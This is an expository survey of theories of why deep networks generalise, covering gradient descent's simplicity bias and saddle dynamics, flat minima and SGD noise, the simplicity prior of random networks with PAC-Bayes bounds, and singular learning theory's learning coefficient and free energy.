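As Soudry and colleagues recount, Gunasekar and co-workers conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on the factors finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm if the initial weights and the steps are infinitesimally small. For this table, however, a direct calculation in that limit gives 6, so gradient descent finds the solution with the lower rank rather than the one with the smaller norm.

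*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) lists a 2019 paper by Arora and colleagues among several that found this tendency towards low rank in linear networks. Arora and colleagues concluded that standard regularisers "may not be rich enough" to capture what gradient descent does (quoted in Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021, *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*).

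### Simple functions first

The preference for low rank comes from the order in which the network learns. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) analyses two-layer linear networks whose weights start at a tiny size ε. The correlation between inputs and outputs splits into independent directions with strengths s₁ > s₂ > s₃ > …. While the weights are small, their component along direction k grows as e^(s_k·t), so it becomes noticeable after a time of about ln(1/ε)/s_k.

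A modest difference in strength produces a large difference in the weights. When the component along the first direction reaches about 1, the component along the second is only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). If ε is 0.0001 and the second direction is half as strong as the first, the second component is about 0.01.

In the table with a missing entry, the strongest direction grows first and can fit all three known entries by itself if the fourth is 6. The errors and the gradient then fall to zero before a second direction has had time to grow, so learning stops at a simple function.

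When one direction cannot fit the data, training continues in stages. After learning the first direction, the network approaches a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. The loss stays almost flat while the next direction grows, and then drops sharply. Zhang, Saxe and Latham tested this on linear networks with 100 hidden units, using three directions with strengths in the proportions 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The loss curve had the expected plateaus and drops. When they made the strengths equal, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned all three directions at once. Larger initial weights also shortened the plateaus.

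The same paper shows why a wide network can behave like a narrow one for part of its training. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical under gradient flow, and a network with one fewer unit could compute the same function. Training tends to move from near one such effectively narrow network to near a slightly wider one. In this theory, a function is therefore simple if few units are enough to express it, which means few kinks for ReLU networks and few attention heads for attention models.

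In simplified attention models the stages have a different cause. Each head grows faster the larger it is, roughly according to dv/dt = v². If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is still at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. A small random difference in initial size therefore decides which head learns first. In experiments with 25 heads, the plateaus remained even when the data gave no direction an advantage, as this explanation predicts. Adding heads shortened the plateaus because it narrowed the gaps between the initial sizes, while widening the linear networks made little difference.

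Researchers have also observed simple-to-complex learning in larger networks. Kalimeris and colleagues found in 2019 that a linear classifier could account for most of a deep network's early progress, according to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*. Zhang, Saxe and Latham cite this result and a 2023 paper by Refinetti and colleagues among many reports of networks learning functions of increasing complexity. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* describes networks as first using simple statistics of the data, such as averages, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later more complicated patterns.

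The theory is still far from covering these networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham derive the dynamics only for two-layer networks, partly by heuristic argument. They expect no such stages when the initial weights are large and random, and probably none in general in networks with the common tanh activation. Bantzis and colleagues study deep ReLU networks, but only as they leave the first saddle, where all weights are zero. Along the best escape route, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which is a factor of 2 at layer 16. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes proving results for the whole of training as an open problem, especially in deeper networks. Simon and colleagues nevertheless expect a theory of deep learning to emerge from five lines of work, including solvable models like these.

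Gradient descent can take longer to learn a function that has a shorter description. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023) measures difficulty by the "leap", roughly the largest number of new input coordinates that a network has to learn at once. With inputs of +1 and −1, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one new coordinate. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3, because there is no simpler term for the network to learn first. For inputs with d coordinates, the paper conjectures that learning takes a time of about d² for the sum and d³ for the product. With d = 1,000, the product would take about a thousand times as long, although its formula is shorter.

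The order of learning depends on the optimiser as well as on the data and the network. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the optimiser Muon that makes all the singular values of each weight matrix's update equal. In linear networks, spectral descent avoids the saddles and learns strong and weak directions at a more even pace. It is faster and better at picking up patterns that are rare in the training data, but it loses gradient descent's simplicity bias towards learning the strongest directions first.

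### Step size and flat minima

The discussion so far has covered only training with very small steps and no noise. In practice, developers use large steps and small random batches, and many researchers have thought that these choices are why SGD finds solutions that generalise.

The step size η affects which minima gradient descent can settle at, because sharp minima are unstable when the steps are too large. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ in some direction, one step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. If λ is more than 2/η, the distance grows. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 therefore cannot settle at a minimum with a curvature above 20 in any direction.

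Sharpness, however, depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. For example, suppose a network with weights u and v outputs u·v·x and is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with half the squared error. The solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so they generalise equally well. But the largest curvature of the loss, which is u² + v² at these solutions, is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. In ReLU networks, too, one layer can be scaled up and the next scaled down without changing the function. For flatness to explain generalisation, it has to distinguish between functions, not just between different weights for the same function.

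Flatness still has some empirical support. Geiping and colleagues cite a large comparison in which measures of flatness were among the most promising predictors of generalisation. They also describe experiments in which gradient descent found flat minima even without random batches, when the step size was close to the limit of stability.

One proposed explanation is that the training and test losses have slightly different minima, and that in a flat region the shift between them raises the test loss only slightly. A comment on Quintin's review objects that this restates the question, because it leaves unexplained why the two minima are close together. One reply is that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so weights that fit one should be near weights that fit the other. But weights that memorise random labels also fit their training data, and no nearby weights do well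 on new random labels, so the closeness of the two minima still needs explaining.

### Does SGD prefer shared features?

Random batches add another condition for stability. At a minimum of the total loss, one batch may push the weights one way and the next batch another. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, measure how far the training examples share the same directions of curvature in the loss, which they call coherence. If each example depends on its own hidden unit, as in a two-layer network that memorises its data, the examples share no directions. Coherence is higher if the examples share features. For a given largest curvature λ₁, their analysis shows that SGD must diverge above a step size proportional to coherence/λ₁, so shared features make a solution more stable.

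Chang and Khanna tried to turn this into a proof of simplicity bias. In their example, the label is the product of the first two input coordinates. They construct networks that fit the data perfectly using C coordinates, where C may be larger than necessary. All of these networks have the same total curvature, but each additional coordinate halves the coherence, and they conclude that SGD favours the simpler networks.

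The threshold does not favour the simpler solution. Each additional coordinate also halves the largest curvature λ₁, because it spreads the same total over twice as many hidden units, so the ratio coherence/λ₁ stays roughly the same. In an experiment with 100 examples, training converged faster near the simpler solutions, but that is a difference in speed, not in which solutions are stable.

Chang and Khanna also analysed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser designed to find flat minima. SAM first moves a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. They predict that SAM avoids sharp minima and favours coherent solutions more strongly than SGD does. In their measurements on a two-layer network, the largest curvature fell from 6.8 with SGD to 3.8 with SAM at ρ = 0.1, as predicted. The number of components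 needed to describe 90% of the variation in the learned features fell slightly, from an average of 6.2 to 5.6. But coherence also fell, from 134 to 66, which seems to conflict with the predicted preference for coherent solutions. The theory approximates the loss near a minimum, and Chang and Khanna leave tests on larger models to future work.

### Matching SGD without noise

Geiping and colleagues tested whether random batches are necessary for good generalisation. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard residual convolutional network, on CIFAR10 with all 50,000 training images in every batch. With default settings, full-batch gradient descent found sharp solutions, and the network neither trained nor generalised well. After they took more steps, clipped large gradients and added an explicit penalty, the network reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline with the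 same kind of data augmentation. Accuracy was still above 95% without random augmentation, which removed all remaining randomness from the gradients.

The penalty imitates an effect of SGD. Earlier work had shown that SGD with small but finite steps approximately follows the gradient of a modified loss:

training loss + (η/4) · (average over batches of ‖gradient on the batch‖²)

The average of the squared batch gradients equals the square of the full gradient plus the variance between batches. SGD therefore tends to avoid regions where different batches push the weights in different directions. Full-batch gradient descent lacks the variance term, so Geiping and colleagues explicitly added a similar penalty on the gradients.

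This penalty cannot rank solutions that fit every example exactly under the squared loss, because the gradient on each example is zero at all of them. If it affects generalisation there, it must do so by changing the path to the solution.

Kale and colleagues showed that no regulariser chosen independently of the data can explain SGD's success in general. Geiping and colleagues' result is compatible with this because their penalty depends on the training examples. Together, the two results suggest that if SGD's noise acts like a regulariser, that regulariser must depend on the data.

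The experiment refutes the strong claim that deep learning generalises because of random batches, at least for one architecture on CIFAR10. Noise may still have an effect, since Geiping and colleagues needed a carefully tuned substitute for it. A step over the full dataset also takes far more computation than a step of SGD. The experiment leaves open whether gradient descent itself matters, because the network still started from random weights and followed the gradient. Testing this requires a method of finding networks without gradients, such as Guess and Check.

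The optimiser's preference depends on the architecture, even where that preference can be proved. Gradient descent completed the table differently when it adjusted two factors instead of the entries, although using factors changed only the parameter-function map.

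## The view that the architecture selects: random networks favour simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues argued in 2018 that the parameter-function map mostly determines which functions deep networks learn, because it gives simple functions a far larger share of weight space than complex ones. If they are right, networks with random weights should favour simple functions before any training.

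### The prior over functions

The prior P(f) is the probability that a network computes the function f when its weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, such as the one used to initialise them for training.

A single unit with two input bits is small enough to analyse by hand. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The two weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution, centred on zero.

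| Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Weights that produce them | P(f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | both negative | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | both positive | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | w₂ positive, w₁ negative but smaller in size | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative but smaller in size | 1/8 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |

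Even here the prior is uneven, and the number of 1s in the output is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) recounts an earlier theorem that, for such a unit with any number of input bits, every possible number of 1s is equally likely. With seven bits, the unit therefore outputs 0 on every input with probability 1/128, whereas a uniform draw from all Boolean functions on seven bits would pick that function with probability 2^(−128).

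### A bound from algorithmic information theory

A general argument links probability to description length. Suppose that a map g turns inputs into outputs, and that P(x) is the chance that a random input produces x. Anyone who knows g and the size n of its inputs can run g on every input and work out the probability of each output. A standard code then gives each output a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so that common outputs get short codewords. A program containing g, n and the codeword can print x, which means that

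K(x) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + K(g) + K(n) + constant

Rearranging this puts a ceiling on P(x) that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Because nobody can compute K, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version with a computable estimate K̃ in its place:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the map and on the choice of estimate, but not on f. The bound needs several conditions:

- The map must be simple, so that describing it takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output.
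- There must be many more inputs than outputs, and many outputs.
- The map must be nonlinear.
- The map must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which have a short program but look complex to any practical compressor.

For a network, the map takes the weights to the function they produce. Describing the map requires only the architecture and the rules for evaluating it, and the length of this description grows roughly as log n, where n is the number of input bits to the network. A typical Boolean function needs 2^n bits, so the first condition holds when n is large. It is doubtful for seven-bit functions, which need only 128 bits, because a program that builds and runs a network may well be longer than that. At that size, only experiment can show whether the bound describes networks well.

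The bound also sets only an upper limit on probability, so it keeps complex functions improbable but allows simple ones to be improbable too. The two-bit unit, for example, can never compute "both inputs are 1", which is as simple as the functions it does compute. A map that gave all functions the same probability would also satisfy the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the argument cannot prove that networks have a bias, and claim only that any bias will be towards simple functions.

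### Ten billion random networks

To measure the prior, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a ReLU network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units. They made 10 billion draws from one distribution and 10 million from each of several others, and counted how often each function appeared.

They wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and scored its complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which splits the string into words by looking for repeats. A constant string scores 7. Any other string scores 7 times its number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. The alternating string 0101… splits into three words (0, 1 and one long repeat), so it scores 21.

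The function ranked r-th by frequency had a probability of about 1/(89r), whichever distribution the weights came from. This is Zipf's law, and the 89 is the natural logarithm of 2^128 rather than a fitted constant. The most common function therefore appears about once in 89 draws and the thousandth about once in 89,000. If the law holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10 billion draws can show only about eight orders directly.

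All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, as the bound requires. The preference extended beyond functions that nearly always give the same output, since the trained networks' errors still tended to rise with the target function's complexity when the target had equal numbers of 0s and 1s as outputs.

### Weakening the bias

These results show that random networks favour simple functions and that trained networks learn simple functions well, but some other property of networks could explain why they learn them well. A better test would change the bias and see whether generalisation changes with it. Changing the distribution of the weights barely affects the prior of a ReLU network, so Mingard and colleagues used tanh units, which map any number to between −1 and 1.

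If the random weights have a small spread σ_w, a tanh network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If the spread is large, the network is in the chaotic regime, where each layer magnifies small differences between inputs. After enough layers, inputs that differ in one bit can have almost unrelated outputs. Mingard and colleagues showed in the 2023 version of their paper that in the limit of infinite width, depth and spread, the outputs become independent coin tosses and every function has the same prior probability.

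Their seven-bit experiments used ten layers of 40 units and varied σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8 it still strongly favoured simple functions, and they estimate that the simplest were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is 2^(−128), so even the simplest functions had a probability of only about 3 × 10^(−14).

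Such a strong preference for simple functions isn't enough, because there are many more complex functions. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this at σ_w = 1. If the probability instead falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the total for complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K), and functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 20. Complex functions dominated in this way at σ_w = 8.

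Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 network made far more errors on the other 64 inputs than the σ_w = 1 network. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the function the σ_w = 1 network learned most often was typically simpler. The difference between the two networks shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did poorly.

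In another experiment, with 100 training examples, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit beyond the complexity of the target, the error of a learner with no bias grew steadily, but that of the σ_w = 1 network hardly changed. A strong enough prior thus has the same effect as restricting the function class, as Wilson expects of a soft inductive bias.

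### Separating the architecture from the data

Bayes' rule divides the explanation into two parts. The prior P(f) depends on the architecture and not on the data. The likelihood is the probability that f fits the training examples, and it depends on the data and not on the network. For a function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, the average likelihood over training sets of size m is

(1 − ε)^m

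With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits them all in about one in 850 training sets, and a function that is wrong on half of inputs does so in about 5 in 10^20. The data therefore quickly eliminate inaccurate functions, and the choice among the accurate ones depends on the prior.

Nobody can do this calculation for each of 2^128 functions, so Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity. For each level K, they multiplied the prior probability P(K) by the average likelihood of the five most accurate functions they knew of at that level. They used this to predict how complex the learned functions should be. The prediction matched the main trends in networks trained by a variant of SGD, for different targets, training-set sizes and values of σ_w. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

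Changing σ_w also changes where training starts, and the simple-to-complex learning described in the last section depends on small initial weights. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment alone whether σ_w acts through the prior or through the path of gradient descent. But the prediction matches the results using only random sampling and the data, without any information about gradients. This favours the prior as the main cause in this small system, though it does not establish how closely SGD follows the prior in general.

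Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR10, although they could not calculate the likelihoods for these datasets. Increasing σ_w or the number of layers in tanh networks worsened test accuracy, and randomly initialised networks with a larger σ_w produced more complex labellings of the images. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the network with the stronger simplicity bias.

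### Which components set the bias

In the tanh experiments, a larger σ_w weakened the preference for simplicity but did not remove it. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested which network components produce this preference. They evaluated networks with random weights on a two-dimensional grid with coordinates between −1 and 1, so that each function became a greyscale picture. They measured each picture's complexity by the average frequency of its component waves, the average order of its component polynomials, and Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

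| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Width | Other activation functions, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

Virtually all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. These networks can also compute complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random sampling is very unlikely to produce. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections kept complexity low for every activation function, because they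 let signals bypass the nonlinear units.

The effect of depth therefore depends on the activation function. In tanh networks, more layers can push the prior towards chaos. In the seven-bit ReLU networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that functions became more complex when the number of hidden layers rose from zero to two, probably because the network could then express more functions. The functions became simpler again with five and eight layers. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that in infinitely wide ReLU networks, the bias towards functions that give most inputs the same output grows steadily with depth.

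Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture favours a particular level of complexity, which need not be low, and that networks generalise better when this level suits the target. They found that the complexity of a network's function before training correlates strongly with its complexity after training. Architectures that favour complex functions can do better on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where a small change in the input changes the answer abruptly. They also built a network with no preference among frequencies, which gradient descent could train but which was useless in practice.

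On this account, the usual components favour simplicity partly because researchers kept the ones that worked on their data. People normally credit ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation with making training numerically easier, but Teney and colleagues suggest that the bias towards simplicity also helps explain their success. They also found that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, produce low-complexity sequences when their weights are random.

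### How the prior restores a guarantee

Suppose that one random draw in Guess and Check computes the target function with probability p. As *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes for the chance of fitting the data, the expected wait for a success is then at most 1/p draws. This also limits the risk of the function that the procedure returns:

1. The chance that N draws all miss the target is at most (1 − p)^N, which is below e^(−pN). With N = ln(2/δ)/p, this chance is at most δ/2, so Guess and Check almost certainly stops within N draws.
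2. The draws do not depend on the training data. We can therefore imagine making all N in advance, which turns them into a finite class of N functions chosen before anyone saw the examples.
3. The classical bound for a finite class and zero training error applies to every function in that list, with the other δ/2 as its failure probability.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned function f therefore has

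R(f) ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln ln(2/δ) + ln(2/δ)) / m

The network may be able to express 2^128 functions, but Guess and Check learns as if it were choosing from a class of about 1/p functions, where p is the target's prior probability. The guarantee covers whatever function the procedure returns, even if that function isn't the target and has a tiny prior probability.

For the seven-bit ReLU network, Zipf's law gives the target function's probability p. If the 64 examples are drawn independently, the error bound at 95% confidence is about 15% when the target is the most common function and 26% when it is the thousandth most common. For a target with probability 2^(−128), the bound is 146%, so it guarantees nothing.

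*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to targets that a narrower network, called the teacher, can compute. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output can copy a teacher with five hidden units if five of its own hidden units have the teacher's 5,005 weights and the other 995 have output weights of zero. This fixes 6,000 weights. The remaining 995,000 can take any values because they feed units that do not affect the output.

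If each weight is equally likely to take any of 256 values, p is at least 2^(−48,000). About 330,000 examples are then enough to guarantee an error below 10%, compared with about 55 million if we count every setting of the 1,001,000 weights as a separate hypothesis. The unused weights do not raise the number of examples needed, because they do not reduce p.

Nobody could run Guess and Check for 2^48,000 draws, so the argument is useful only for understanding which functions typically fit the data. It also works only if the target has a reasonably large prior probability, which depends on the data as well as the network. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about all bounds that rely on a prior. Such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the prior, so they rest on an assumption about the learning problem.

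### Bounds for image classifiers

For real training sets, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes bound that replaces p with P(U), the probability that random weights fit all the training labels. It applies to a learner that picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their prior probabilities, and they assumed that SGD does approximately this. If ε is that learner's average error,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

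P(U) is far too small to measure by sampling, so they estimated it with approximate formulas for Gaussian processes, since an infinitely wide network with random weights is a Gaussian process. On sets of ten MNIST images, the probabilities from the Gaussian process agreed well with those from 10 million random networks of ordinary width.

The table gives their results for networks trained on 10,000 images. Each dataset's ten classes were merged into two, so guessing gives an error of 50%. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

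| Dataset | Convolutional: test error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: test error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds put the datasets in roughly the right order of difficulty, and they rise as the labels become more random, as the true errors do. For CIFAR10, however, they are almost uninformative, and the bound for the fully connected network is higher than the error rate of random guessing. The bounds also depend on the assumed spread of the random weights. When they used the spread measured in trained networks, which was about ten times smaller, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that every bound exceeded 50%. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that SGD may find better solutions than the prior alone would predict.

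Even the informative bounds correspond to tiny probabilities. A bound of 16.9% on MNIST implies that a network with random weights fits all 10,000 labels with a probability of roughly 10^(−800). Choosing each label by coin toss would fit them with a probability of only 10^(−3,010), and the guarantee comes entirely from this difference.

### From seven-bit tables to large models

One objection is that we may learn little about a language model or an image classifier from the Lempel-Ziv complexity of a 128-bit table. The score is a crude substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, and it depends on the order of the inputs in the table.

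Valle Pérez and colleagues reply that the bias towards simple functions does not depend on this particular score. A function's prior probability also correlated with the size of the shortest logical formula they could find for it, and with how often changing an input bit changes the output. They also tested a larger network, a four-layer convolutional one, by drawing random weights and looking at the labels it gave to 1,000 CIFAR10 images. Less complex labellings were again more probable. Mingard and colleagues add that their results for small networks agree closely with calculations for infinitely wide ones, so the basic effect does not seem to depend on network size.

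This reply shows that larger networks favour some kind of simplicity, but not that they favour low Kolmogorov complexity. The image experiments measured the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. This ratio measures smoothness, and a function can change abruptly while having a very short program. For example, the parity function, which indicates whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, changes its output whenever a single bit changes. Mingard and colleagues report that their networks can do worse than chance on it. In 2023 they noted that, to their knowledge, nobody had compared different complexity measures on image datasets.

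*Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects to the further step of treating the network's prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal prior, a theoretical ideal that weights every hypothesis by the lengths of the programs that produce it. Any predictor favours short descriptions in some language, so calling its bias "simplicity" adds little unless there is a reason to prefer that language. In 2023, Mingard and colleagues had left open whether the connection between the two priors was superficial or profound. The 1/p guarantee holds either way, because it depends only on the probability of the target.

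Mingard and colleagues limit their claim in another way. They think much recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias of random weights. In particular, they expect feature learning to be important in explaining why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets, but infinitely wide networks of the kind used in their calculations cannot learn new features from data.

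## The view that loss-landscape geometry selects: singular learning theory

The chance that random weights compute a function depends on the total volume of the weights that compute it. Singular learning theory (SLT) concerns only the volume of weights whose loss is close to the minimum, and how fast that volume shrinks as the allowed gap from the minimum narrows. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet describes SLT as a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics that gets non-trivial results from weak assumptions. SLT's central quantity goes back to a 2001 paper by Sumio Watanabe.

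### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model assigns a probability p(y|x, w) to each output y, given the input x and the weights w. The model is regular if different weights always give different probabilities and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Otherwise, it is singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how fast the probabilities change as the weights move in each direction, and it is positive definite if every direction has some effect.

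The two-weight network from the discussion of sharpness, written here as a·b·x, fails both, since many pairs (a, b) have the same product. Under the squared error, its Fisher information matrix is the average of x² times

( b²  ab )
( ab  a² )

The determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0 for all weights. Moving a little in the direction (a, −b) raises one factor and lowers the other in proportion, so the output stays the same to first order. At a = b = 0 the whole matrix is zero, so no small movement has a first-order effect.

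Larger networks have the same problem wherever a hidden unit is unused or duplicates another. When two units are duplicates, the network's output depends only on the sum of their output weights.

Parameter counting fails for such models. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a classical rule for choosing between models, adds a penalty of (d/2)·ln n to a model's total loss on n examples, where d is the number of weights. For the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 images, the penalty is about 8.9 million. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10 per image, or about 115,000 in total. Guessing therefore gets a better BIC score than the network, which has 86% test accuracy. The BIC's derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best weights, which is false for a singular model.

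### Measuring the room around a solution

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. Watanabe showed that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(k−1)

The exponent λ is the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), or learning coefficient. The whole number k is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so a larger region of weight space does nearly as well.

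With a single weight w and an excess loss of w², the condition w² < ε holds for w between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The table adds two cases with two weights, with each weight between −1 and 1.

| Excess loss | Volume within ε | λ | Volume at ε = 10^(−4) | Volume at ε = 10^(−8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
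| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| a² + b² | πε | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.00000003 |
| (ab)² | 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.004 |

The last row is, up to a constant factor, the loss of the network a·b·x when the right answer is always zero. The loss is lowest wherever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best weights form a cross. Near either arm but away from the centre, only one weight matters, so λ is 1/2. The centre has the same λ, but its multiplicity is 2, which adds the logarithm.

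In a regular model with d weights, the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is an ellipsoid whose axis lengths are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 for every minimum and every dataset. Curvature affects only the constant c. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and can differ between minima.

If the excess loss is a product of even powers, such as a²b⁴, then λ is the smallest value of 1/(power), here 1/4, and k counts the ties for smallest. Other losses need a change of variables first. For a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv gives u²·(1 + v²). The substitution also scales areas by |u|, which raises the numerator in 1/(power) by 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table. A 1964 theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable variables exist whenever the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point.

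λ also depends on the function to be learned. A linear network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs has 200 weights, so d/2 is 100. A formula by Miki Aoyagi gives λ = 50 if the true map has full rank, 42 if it has rank two, and 37.5 if the true output is always zero. Simpler targets have a lower λ in this model.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is this exponent calculated for the neighbourhood of one setting of the weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the allowed excess loss halves. They also prove that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. The LLC therefore has the same value, 1/2, at every solution of the two-weight network for the target y = x, whereas sharpness varies between solutions.

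### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over the weights and multiplies it by the probability that each setting gives to the training labels. Let L_n(w) be the average training loss on n examples, measured as −ln p for the right label. The posterior probability of a region of weight space is then proportional to

Z = ∫ prior(w) · e^(−n·L_n(w)) dw

where the integral covers the region. The free energy is F = −ln Z, so the posterior favours regions with low free energy. If w* is the best point in the region, Watanabe's formula is

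F = n·L_n(w*) + λ ln n − (k − 1) ln ln n + (a term that stays bounded)

The second term comes from the volume of weights with low excess loss. Weights with an excess loss well above 1/n contribute almost nothing to Z, because the exponential suppresses them. The remaining weights have a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) up to logarithmic factors. Taking the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) gives λ ln n.

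If two regions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ has the higher posterior probability. For a difference of 10 in λ and 1,000 examples, the two leading terms give a ratio of 1,000^10 = 10^30. A Bayesian learner can therefore strongly favour one of two solutions that have the same empirical risk.

Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's generalisation error is λ/n to leading order, where the error is the expected loss on a new example minus the lowest possible loss. One can see why from the prequential code, in which the learner predicts each label before seeing it. The free energy of the whole weight space is exactly a Bayesian learner's total loss on those predictions. The next example therefore costs, beyond the unavoidable loss, about

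λ ln(n + 1) − λ ln n ≈ λ/n

With the rank-two target and 10,000 examples, the linear network's excess error is about 0.0042, compared with 0.01 for a regular model with 200 weights.

The formulas hold under several conditions:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The weights lie in a bounded region, and the prior is positive around the best ones.
- The log-probabilities are analytic in the weights, which ReLU units violate at their kinks.
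- All the best weights in the region give the same predictions, and the variance of the log-probability ratio between them and any other weights is at most a fixed multiple of its mean. Both parts hold automatically if the network can represent the true distribution exactly.
- For the free energy around one solution w*, no equally good point nearby has a lower λ.

Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the fourth condition is for real data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) calls the first condition, independence, a severe weakness when the data is language, although one can treat separate chunks of text as the examples during pretraining. The λ/n law also describes predictions averaged over the whole posterior, not those of a single trained network.

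### When a worse fit wins

The two leading terms can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that region A has the lower loss, while region B has a loss 0.01 higher but a λ lower by 10. Then, ignoring the smaller terms,

F(B) − F(A) = 0.01·n − 10·ln n

B has the higher posterior probability as long as this is negative, which lasts until about 9,100 examples. The posterior odds are about 10^15 to 1 for B at 5,000 examples, about 2,700 to 1 for A at 10,000, and about 10^44 to 1 for A at 20,000. Watanabe calls the switch a phase transition because it is so abrupt.

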